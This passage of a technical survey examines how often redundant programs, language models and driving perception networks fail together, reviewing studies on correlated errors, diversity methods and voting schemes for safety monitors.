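Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 11,844 groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

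The figures are less impressive given that 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own. Any two of these will always outvote a third program, so groups with at least two of them would have succeeded however strongly the faulty programs' failures were correlated. Simple counting gives 10,296 such groups, which is 87 percent of the groups that never failed. Of the other 7,000 groups, which had at most one failure-free program, only 1,548, or 22 percent, avoided failure.

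A single bad program also explains much of the fall in the average. It failed 10,469 times, which is 56 percent of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, much closer to the groups' average of 131. Voting works well against such an outlier, since no group failed more than 419 times, but much less well against shared mistakes. In each of the three languages, exactly 419 inputs made two or more programs fail, which suggests that one set of inputs caused nearly all the joint failures.

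Choosing one good program would have worked just as well here. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote 11 of the 48 programs, and none ever failed. But a designer may not know in advance which agent will do best, and a vote limits the damage from a bad choice. The experiment covers only one task, which Bishop considers prone to error masking, and only one program for each combination of agent, model and language.

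### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of tasks. They used three styles of prompt to ask twelve language models to solve 224 coding problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then checked whether the remaining programs failed the same tests more often than expected.

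If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and the failures are spread at random, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. Two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests should share 1.25 failures on average. If they share 4, that is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. In the study, 66 percent of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72 percent did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

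To measure the practical effect, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability of one program).

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting achieves the whole gain possible if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it achieves none. The average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. The effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so adding two more programs hardly changed the fraction of the possible gain that voting achieved.

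The choice of model mattered most, as the results for groups of five show.

| How the five programs were chosen | Redundancy effectiveness |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

One of the prompt styles explicitly asked for unconventional solutions, but this made little difference to which tests the programs failed.

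Groups with higher effectiveness can still be less reliable. Groups of five programs from a single model had an average reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, even though voting achieved a smaller part of the possible gain in the single-model groups. This is probably because good models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. A designer who replaced a good program with a worse one to increase diversity could therefore make the system less reliable.

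The independent prediction also assumes that every test in a set is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that if difficulty varied, even programs written completely separately would fall short of the prediction. An effectiveness of 0.44 therefore doesn't prove that the models copied the same solution or learned it from the same source. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing shared failures on ordinary inputs and edge cases separately, but difficulty can also vary within each group.

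The researchers also left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and included older and smaller models in their tests. Stronger models had more distinctive failures. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, exceeded the expected overlap by 0.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.4 for the most correlated pair of weak models. When the researchers inspected faulty programs by hand, they found that even programs failing different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

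## Why learned controllers make the same mistakes

Trained networks, like separately written programs, can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Training adds other ways for one mistake to reach both channels. A training program adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Flaws in the examples, the starting weights or the way the program scores a match can therefore end up in every network trained with them.

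### How training gives two networks the same mistake

Training controls a network's output only where there are examples. On other inputs, the output depends on which examples the input resembles. If two networks learn from drives that include no overturned lorries, both may treat a white lorry roof lying across the road as bright, open sky. Collecting separate data for each network only partly solves this problem, because events rare in one set of drives are usually rare in another.

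Networks trained on the same wrong labels can learn the same mistakes. Annotators sometimes leave objects unlabelled, as they did in the driving data that Kang and colleagues checked, and training on these incomplete labels penalises every network for detecting the same real objects. Random slips partly cancel out over many examples, but if annotators regularly leave out people half hidden behind parked cars, both networks learn to ignore them. A test set labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because it leaves those people out too, so ignoring them counts as correct.

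Developers often start from a pretrained base, a network already trained on a large general collection of images, and train it further for their own task. The base turns an image into internal features, which the later training largely reuses. If the base gives a wheelchair user and a parked bicycle nearly the same features, two controllers built on it may both confuse them, even if separate teams trained them on data from separate drives.

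A network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, limits the detail it can use. Suppose two detectors divide the image into cells 16 pixels wide and compute one set of features per cell. A distant pedestrian six pixels wide fills only a small part of a cell, so both detectors may fail to distinguish the pedestrian from the background.

The objective is the formula that training tries to minimise. Suppose human drivers pass the crate from the earlier example 2 metres to the left half the time and 2 metres to the right the other half, and nothing in the image shows which side they will choose. If the objective is the average squared distance from the human path, always passing on the left scores

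(0² + 4²) / 2 = 8,

while driving along the centre line scores 2² = 4. Training therefore pushes both networks towards the centre line, where the crate is. Their plans agree closely, although the data are accurate and the hardware works.

A company that builds both channels of a car may well use the same recorded drives, annotators and pretrained model for both. If the channels then make the same error, it is hard to tell which of these caused it.

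### Inputs crafted to mislead a network

An adversarial input is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Such inputs often mislead other networks too.

The simplest case is a network that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "stop sign". Let the image have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can darken each pixel that has a positive weight and brighten each one that has a negative weight. Changing every pixel by just 0.02 lowers the score by

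10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

Now suppose a second network's weights have the same sign as the first network's for 75 percent of the pixels. Three-quarters of the attacker's changes lower the second network's score and a quarter raise it, so it falls by 1, half as much as the first network's. The signs match so often because both networks learned from similar examples, in which the same patterns indicate a stop sign. If the signs matched only half the time, as they would by chance, the attack would barely affect the second network.

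Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave roughly like one when the changes are small. An attacker may therefore be able to craft the input using a substitute trained on similar data, without access to the car's own networks. The attack doesn't always carry over, and the second network may give a different wrong answer, which a monitor would detect. But an attacker with substitutes for both channels can look for changes that push both towards the same wrong answer.

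### Measuring how often two networks fail together

The table shows invented results for two networks that classify 1,000 images as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or an empty road.

| | Network 2 right | Network 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 right | 840 | 60 |
| Network 1 wrong | 60 | 40 (30 with the same wrong answer) |

The joint error rate is the share of images that both networks get wrong, here 4 percent. Each network is wrong on 10 percent of images, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1 percent. The joint error rate alone does not show whether errors are related, because two networks with independent errors, each wrong on 20 percent of images, would also have a joint error rate of 4 percent.

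The correlation of errors takes each network's error rate into account. If the networks are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here the correlation is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.33. The correlation can be misleading when one network is much better than the other. If network 2 made only 25 errors, the correlation would be just 0.48 even if network 1 also got all 25 of those images wrong.

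When both networks are wrong, they give the same answer in 30 of 40 cases, or 75 percent. With three possible wrong answers, random choices would agree 33 percent of the time. This measure does not depend on how often both networks are wrong, so three matching answers out of four joint errors would also give 75 percent. For a yes-or-no question it is always 100 percent, because there is only one wrong answer.

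Some wrong answers are also common to almost every model. Many networks, for example, classify a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist. Suppose any two other networks give the same wrong answer for 70 percent of the images they both get wrong. A pair that does so for 75 percent is then only slightly above the usual rate.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for both accuracy and attractive wrong answers. They start with the share of matching wrong answers among the cases where at least one model is wrong, which is 30/160 = 0.19 in the example. For independent models, the expected value is

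p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h,

where h is the chance that two wrong answers match, estimated from the other models in the study. With h = 0.70 this gives 0.04. The corrected score is the excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

(0.19 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.16.

If the networks chose their wrong answers at random, h would be 0.33 and the score would barely change, to 0.17. Most of the score in this example comes from the networks failing on the same images, not from choosing the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines the two effects.

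The correction can also remove part of the danger from the score. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer because they all learned from similar data, that tendency is itself a shared cause of failure. The corrected score shows whether this pair is more alike than other pairs. But a car that relied on these two networks would still accept a wrong answer on 3 percent of images, whatever the corrected score.

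Wrong labels in the test set distort all of these measures. If ten labels are wrong and both networks correctly identify those images, the table counts ten matching errors that neither network made. As the networks become more accurate, such labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

For detectors, the result also depends on whether one counts images or objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of an image containing a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Both detectors failed on the image as a whole, but at least one was right about two-thirds of the objects, and both were right about one-third. Nagao and Machida call the first share coverage and the second certainty, and show that any voting rule's reliability lies between them. High certainty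 is not always good for redundancy, since it may mean that the detectors are so alike that the second adds little.

### Small networks trained separately

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic of the University of Wuppertal tested whether neural networks fail independently. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or objects in small colour photographs. The training images, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights could each be the same or different for the two networks in a pair. They tried all eight combinations ten times each.

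| Training images | Letters, correlation of errors | Letters, average accuracy | Photographs, correlation of errors | Photographs, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, but the architectural change was small, adding only a third convolutional layer to a network that had two.

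Separate training images lowered the correlation but did not make joint errors rarer. For two networks with the same error rate p, the correlation formula can be rearranged as

P(both wrong) = ρp(1 − p) + p².

On letters, this gives a joint error rate of about 6.5 percent whether the networks trained on the same images or different ones, because the lower accuracy of networks trained on different images offsets their lower correlation. On photographs, the joint error rate rises from about 22 percent with the same images to 26 percent with different ones. Lower correlation alone therefore does not make a pair safer. It is unclear why the networks trained on different images were less accurate, since according to the paper every network trained on half of the data.

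Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the four most confident groups, the correlation on letters was between 0.98 and 1.0, even when the networks differed in all three respects. For networks that differed in all three, it was 0.27 in the least confident group. When both networks were confident, they were therefore almost always right together or wrong together. Some of the confident errors may come from mislabelled images, but a monitor could not detect any real ones by looking for low confidence.

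Different views of an object had a larger effect. The researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that received identical images of letters. The comparison is rough because digits and letters are different tasks, but it suggests that sharing an input is a strong cause of joint errors.

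Even a low correlation between two networks' errors matters when failures are rare, as does a small β in the beta-factor model. If each network is wrong on one frame in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.01, both are wrong on 11 frames in a million, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent.

Proving that the correlation is low enough is also difficult. Suppose two channels must not be wrong together on more than one frame in a million. Testing this directly at 95 percent confidence takes about 3 million frames without a joint failure. If the channels were known to be independent, each could be wrong once in 1,000 frames, and a few thousand frames per channel would be enough to test this. But by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is below 0.001 takes about 2.7 million frames, almost as many as the direct test.

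Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. The networks were tiny and often wrong, so the correlations are not estimates for a car's perception software.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models are easier to compare at scale because many developers' models have answered the same test questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

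The lower half of the table shows how much more similar two models' errors were when the models shared a feature, with the other features in the analysis held constant.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or résumé–job pairs | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | – |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% | – |
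| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | No clear effect |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | – | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 in correlation |

Almost every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. For résumés, where there is no single right answer, Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' deviations from human ratings. Mistaken ratings can distort this measure, much as wrong labels can distort the rate of agreement on wrong answers. If a person rates a résumé too low, both models appear to rate it too high, which raises the correlation even if the models have nothing in common.

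Two of Meta's Llama models, one that handles images and an earlier one that handles only text, gave the same answer on 97 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues say this is consistent with the image model having been built on the text model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Different developer names are therefore weak evidence that two models have separate origins.

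The link between accuracy and agreement has at least two possible explanations. Better models may learn the same misconceptions from similar text. Alternatively, accurate models may make most of their remaining errors on questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a wrong answer key, where any two models would agree. Comparing the results with random guessing does not distinguish between these explanations.

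Accurate models can also agree more often when both are wrong, yet give fewer matching wrong answers overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 5 percent and give the same wrong answer on 80 percent of those. The weak pair gives matching wrong answers on 10 percent of all questions, and the strong pair on 4 percent. The strong pair is safer, but comparing its answers catches a smaller share of its joint errors.

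### Predicting joint errors from the way models write

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which models will fail together without access to the models' weights or training data. They inferred how alike the models were from text the models wrote. Their paper's title includes the phrase "generative process", but they did not use records of how developers produced the models.

They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. If C is the length of a text after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

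(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where xy is the two texts joined. If they compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The more patterns the texts share, the smaller the distance. The researchers also scrambled the order of the bytes in each text and measured the distance again. They then removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled version could explain, leaving the part that depends on order.

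They compared the result with the corrected score for matching wrong answers on ten separate sets of test questions. The average score fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between writing distance and joint failure was −0.22 (95 percent interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but its interval excluded zero on only four.

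This relationship is modest and depends on the scrambling correction. Without it, pairs with a greater compression distance had slightly more joint failures rather than fewer. The researchers did not test whether choosing models that write differently improves a vote. The method may help compare pairs of models whose origins are secret, but it can't show whether a shared error came from data, architecture or a common base.

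### Does belonging to the same model family matter?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found no clear effect of model family, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 529 estimation questions, such as how much coffee a city drinks in a year, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

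Most of a model's error on a given question was the same each time it answered. For a typical model, this repeated part made up 91 percent of the error variance. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent.

Different models also made similar errors. The correlation between two models' average errors across the questions was 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions were given less weight. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, but this tendency explained a median of only 17 percent of the repeated error.

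The researchers checked whether a faulty answer key could explain the shared errors. They flagged 29 questions where the models agreed but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions reduced the models' shared average error by only 5 percent, so the answer key was not the main cause.

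Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for pairs from different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation was 0.871 for pairs from the same generation of a family, compared with 0.824 for the rest. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 according to a standard test, but the analysis was exploratory, and the list of models suggests that there were only about six same-generation pairs.

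The two studies probably differ for several reasons. Kim and colleagues had over 60,000 pairs of models from Hugging Face, enough to detect a small effect, while Fortuna and Bertalanič had 105. The studies also measured different things. Related models may prefer the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test without being unusually similar in how far they overestimate a quantity. In the estimation study, unrelated models were already so alike that related models could be only slightly more alike.

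"Family" and "architecture" can also stand for different things. Models that share a base architecture on Hugging Face may be modified copies of the same pretrained model, so part of the 7.6-point effect may come from shared weights and data. Generations of one family can differ in both weights and data, which would explain why similarity was clearer within a generation than across a whole family. In the Wuppertal experiment, by contrast, both networks started from new weights and differed by one layer, so the test isolates the effect of a small structural change.

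Across the studies, models with no obvious connection share many errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer in about 40 percent of the cases where both were wrong, three times the rate expected by chance. Choosing a model from another family removes at most a small part of this overlap.

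### When all the controllers use the same evidence

Models with entirely separate training can still make the same mistake if they receive the same wrong information at run time. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that vote on actions such as shutting down a copy of a database. If three of five agents must approve an action, and three of them read the same outdated status report, that single fault can be enough to get the action approved.

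He and Yu measure this by the smallest number of faults that could reach enough agents to approve an action, which they call the structural epistemic cut. In the example it is 1, even with five voters. The count depends on how far back the designer traces the information. Two agents that must both approve may query different services, which suggests a cut of 2, but if both services read from the same database, the cut is 1.

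Adding voters cannot raise the cut if the number of approvals needed stays the same, because the original three exposed agents can still approve the action. Using three different models doesn't help either if they all read the same report. Three copies of one model with separate sources can have a cut of 2 under a two-of-three vote if the designer counts only faults in the evidence, but the cut falls to 1 if the designer also counts a flaw in the model.

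The cut shows which agents a fault can reach, but not whether the fault misleads them. An agent might, for example, notice that the report is three days old and reject it. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations of programmed faults, and they supply 120 tasks for testing real models.

Agents can also influence one another. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see each other's estimates and revise their own, the spread within groups of five fell by 93 percent, but the error that repeated across a model's answers hardly changed, and the agents were barely more accurate. Driving channels that adopt each other's proposals, as in Motional's design, could have the same problem.

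### Evidence from driving

In cars, one upstream fault can affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software can freeze or delay data before the system combines them. It also describes faults that combine an outside disturbance with wear or a shift in a sensor's position. The effects can look like normal changes in the scene, so a check designed for single faults may miss them.

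Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera detector and a lidar detector missed the same objects on recorded drives. They ran both detectors on the same scenes from the nuScenes collection and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

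| Distance from the car | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

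The two detectors used different sensors and architectures, yet they missed the same objects more often than independent detectors would. Distance makes objects harder for both to detect, since a faraway pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser points. Both detectors missed the same 82 percent of distant pedestrians with few laser points. But distance can't be the only cause, because the misses are still correlated within each distance band.

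Joint misses are 1.8 times as common as independence predicts within 10 metres but only 1.2 times as common beyond 50 metres, even though the correlation between the detectors' misses is higher at long range. Each detector misses most objects at that range, so the joint rate cannot be many times the expected rate, however closely their errors match.

Ignoring ghosts, coverage is 69 percent and certainty is 38 percent by Nagao and Machida's measures. No rule for combining these two lists could find more than 69 percent of the labelled objects. The other 31 percent may overstate the share of hazards that a car with these detectors would overlook. Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed if the detected box overlapped the labelled one too little, so a pedestrian reported slightly out of place could count as a miss. Many of the objects were also far away, and a car gets further chances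 to detect them as it approaches.

The language-model studies show that different names and designs do not guarantee independent errors, and the camera and lidar results show the same for driving perception. The numbers from these studies do not apply directly to driving controllers. Agreement on 60 percent of wrong multiple-choice answers cannot be used to estimate how often two planned paths will be wrong by the same distance. Language models also get many test questions wrong, whereas a driving controller must fail very rarely. Errors common in tests may have different causes from the rare ones that lead to crashes.

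Two channels in one car may also share more data, labels and maps than two rival language models do, because both channels usually come from one company. Rival car companies may share less, since they can record their own drives, whereas rival language-model developers probably train on much of the same public text. An engineer therefore has to measure joint errors on the actual pair of channels, in the conditions where the car will drive.

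Detector results alone also cannot predict the joint errors of complete controllers. If both channels miss a pedestrian behind a parked van, a planner that slows down beside parked vehicles may still avoid a collision. If both place a cyclist half a metre too far to the side, two planners that leave little room may both hit the cyclist.

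## Making learned controllers differ, and what it achieves

Engineers can reduce the mistakes that two networks share by building or training one of them differently. Each change removes some causes of shared mistakes but leaves others, and most also make healthy channels disagree more often.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | What the channels still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
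| Random starting weights | The chance outcome of one training run | Data, labels, architecture, objective, sensor | A second network to run |
| Training examples | Flaws peculiar to one set of recordings | Labelling habits, events rare in both sets | Less data for each network |
| Architecture | The limits of one design, such as coarse image cells | Data, labels, sensor | Often a weaker second network |
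| Training objective | A bias in one formula, or a tendency to choose the same wrong answer | Data, labels, sensor | Lower accuracy and more disagreement |
| Sensor type | Glare, mud or noise that affects one kind of sensor | Labels, rare scenes, some weather | Less information for each channel |
| Rules or physics instead of learning | Training data, labels, pretrained base | The sensor, if they share one, and the designers' assumptions | Coarser output |

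deVadoss and Artzt recommend several of these changes and describe ensembles of separately trained networks as combining models that make independent errors. In experiments, the errors are usually far from independent.

### Starting weights and training examples

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images produce different networks, but they still often fail together. In Gottschalk and colleagues' Wuppertal experiment on letters, when one of two such networks was wrong, the other was also wrong about three-quarters of the time.

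Giving each network its own examples did not make joint errors rarer there, because each network became less accurate. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested whether combining the two networks can recover the lost accuracy. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half and trained one network on each half. Each network scores all ten digits, so they added the two networks' scores and chose the digit with the highest total. They did this for three network designs that used different numbers of bits for weights and internal signals.

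| Bits for weights and signals | Accuracy of each half-trained network | Both combined | One network trained on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 99.42%, 99.56% | 99.57% | 99.58% |
| 1 and 2 | 99.41%, 99.44% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 2 and 2 | 99.45%, 99.30% | 99.57% | 99.61% |

On the 10,000 test images, the combined networks made between one and four more errors than a single network trained on all the data, so splitting the data barely reduced accuracy. Adding the networks' scores hides disagreements between them, because it always produces one answer.

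Digit recognition is an easy case for splitting training data. The same designs still reached 95 to 97 percent accuracy after training on only 1,000 images, so 30,000 were more than enough. But driving data contain few examples of the most dangerous scenes. If a company has ten recordings of overturned lorries, splitting them between two networks leaves each with about five.

### A different architecture

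Doran and Reif also compared networks of different designs, all trained on the full set. In the comparison most useful for a monitor, they paired a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, first with a similar convolutional network and then with a simpler, fully connected one. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Per 10,000 images | Paired with a similar network | Paired with a simpler network |
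|---|---|---|
| Errors by the main network | 42 | 42 |
| Errors where the second network gives the same wrong digit | 24 | 19 |
| All disagreements | 30 | 158 |
| Disagreements where the main network is right | 12 | 135 |

The simpler partner exposed five more of the main network's errors, but it also caused 123 more disagreements in which the main network was right. The partner itself was wrong on 160 images, so most of the disagreements came from its own mistakes. A car that stopped at every disagreement would make many more unnecessary stops to catch those five extra errors.

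Even these two designs made errors that were far from independent. Given their error rates, independent networks would both be wrong on fewer than one image in 10,000, but these were both wrong on 25 in 10,000.

### Penalising shared mistakes

Changing a network's training objective can remove a bias that the original objective caused. In the earlier crate example, minimising the average squared distance from human paths steers a network towards the crate. A second network trained to produce one likely human path would go left or right, and the disagreement would expose the first network's error. If both networks used the new objective, they might disagree because one went left and the other right, even though both paths were safe.

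Training can also penalise shared mistakes directly. In one method that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, the penalty applies whenever one network is wrong. It is

−ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the other network gives to the same wrong answer. Suppose network 1 misreads a 7 as a 1. If network 2 gives "1" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1. Network 2 can therefore reduce the penalty by reading the digit correctly or by choosing a different wrong answer, such as 4. Either would help a monitor, because the networks would then disagree.

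The training program adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual measure of error. With two networks and a weight of 7.5, the correlation on letters fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the networks' combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5 percent. At a weight of 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from more than 91 percent to about 72 percent.

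The researchers also trained groups of five networks, with these results:

| | Trained separately | Penalty weight 10 | Penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| At least one of five right | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| All five right | 85% | 76% | 30% |

With a weight of 10, the share of images that all five networks got wrong fell from 4 to 3 percent. But the share that all five got right fell by 9 percentage points, so a monitor that required unanimity would raise many more alarms. Another penalty targeted the correlation itself and produced negative correlations, but it improved the group's results less.

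These penalties depend on the training labels. If the labels leave out a pedestrian, the training program applies no penalty when both networks report an empty road.

### Different sensors

Different inputs helped more in the Wuppertal tests. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, combining their scores gave 89 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for the best single network. When the networks all saw the same images of letters, combining five of them raised accuracy only from 91 to 92 percent. Penalising shared mistakes did not help further when the views already differed.

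In 2018, Lee, Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach on a one-fifth-scale car (*Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*). Three networks steered it around an oval track. One used GPS data, and the others used a left and a right camera. The networks were Bayesian, so each gave a measure of uncertainty along with its steering command.

To obtain that measure, the researchers ran each network ten times per decision with a random part of its weights switched off. They added the variance of the ten commands to the average noise the network predicted. If three runs gave 4, 5 and 6 degrees, their variance would be 0.67, and predicted noise of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.17. The car followed the network with the lowest total. The researchers did not average the networks' commands because the average could steer the car straight at an obstacle.

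Each network could drive the car alone, but crashed in all ten trials when the researchers added artificial noise to its sensor. The combined system completed 51 laps without a crash, including laps with noise in the GPS or in one or both cameras. With noise in the GPS, the car used the GPS network for 23 percent of its decisions, down from 73 percent. The response to camera noise was weaker. Noise in the left camera roughly doubled its network's uncertainty but reduced the network's share of decisions only from 14 to 10 percent.

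This method selects a channel by confidence and never compares the outputs, so a network that is wrong and confident can take control. All three networks also learned to imitate one automatic driver that had completed 100 laps of the same track in one direction. That driver steered by GPS, so a constant GPS error during the recording could have taught both camera networks the wrong path, even though neither used GPS.

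Doran and Reif changed the input without adding a sensor. They rotated the 11 images of the digit 8 that one of their networks had misclassified, and the network recognised each one at some angle. But the angle that worked varied from image to image, and a car would have no way to determine in advance which version of an image to use.

### Replacing a network with rules

A physical rule can detect things that no one included in the training data. For example, a lidar program could report any solid surface more than 30 centimetres high in the car's lane. It would make the car stop for an overturned lorry even if neither the program nor its authors had encountered one before. Because the program learns no object classes, wrong labels and a faulty pretrained base model cannot affect it.

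The rule may also stop the car for dense spray or a drifting plastic bag, and it can't predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. A camera network that disagrees with the rule about a bag may well be right. A lidar network and the rule may both locate the lorry in the wrong lane if the lidar is out of position.

The people who write rules may also share assumptions with the people who train networks. If both groups assume that obstacles stand on the ground, both channels may overlook a beam sticking out from a lorry at windscreen height.

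### Tests with damaged networks

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested groups of detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. They used the small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5, a public object detector, and damaged some by randomly changing their weights. The simulated car had to follow another vehicle in a single lane.

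With three detectors, the voter required two to report the same type of object in boxes with an intersection over union above 0.8. This threshold is strict, since two boxes of equal size fail to match if one is shifted sideways by more than 11 percent of its width. With two detectors, both had to agree. If the voter found no agreement, it output nothing, and the car kept its current speed and acceleration.

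| Detectors | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One, two or three, all healthy | 0 of 50 |
| One, damaged | 27 of 30 |
| Two, one damaged | 13 of 20 |
| Two, both damaged | 9 of 10 |
| Three, one damaged | 0 of 20 |
| Three, two damaged | 12 of 20 |
| Three, all damaged | 8 of 10 |

In the pairs with one damaged detector, the healthy one could still see the vehicle ahead, but the voter discarded its report when the two disagreed, and the car continued as before. A controlled stop after a lasting disagreement might have prevented some of these collisions, so the results depend on the response to disagreement as well as on the redundancy.

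Three detectors tolerated one damaged copy in all 20 runs. At 95 percent confidence, the collision rate on this one short route could still be as high as 14 percent. Random damage also tends to give each detector different errors, which a majority can outvote. All three detectors come from one family, so they could have learned the same mistake, which a majority vote could then accept.

### DiverseAV: alternate frames for identical agents

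A company can also use differences between inputs to find hardware faults without building a second kind of network. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a design, called DiverseAV. Two copies of one driving program take turns on the same processor. The first receives the odd-numbered frames and the second receives the even-numbered ones. A monitor compares their throttle, brake and steering commands over a short moving window.

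Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, but their bits can differ greatly. If a pixel's brightness rises from 95 to 96, its binary form changes from 01011111 to 01100000, and six of the eight bits flip. A permanent fault that forces the third bit from the left to 1 would turn 95 into 127 but leave 96 unchanged. The fault therefore affects the two copies differently, and their commands may differ enough for the monitor to detect it. If both copies received the same frame, they would make the same error.

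The researchers injected faults into the processors of a simulated car. They counted a fault as dangerous if it caused a collision or moved the car at least 2 metres from its normal path. For faults in the graphics processor, which ran the network, they compared DiverseAV with two alternatives.

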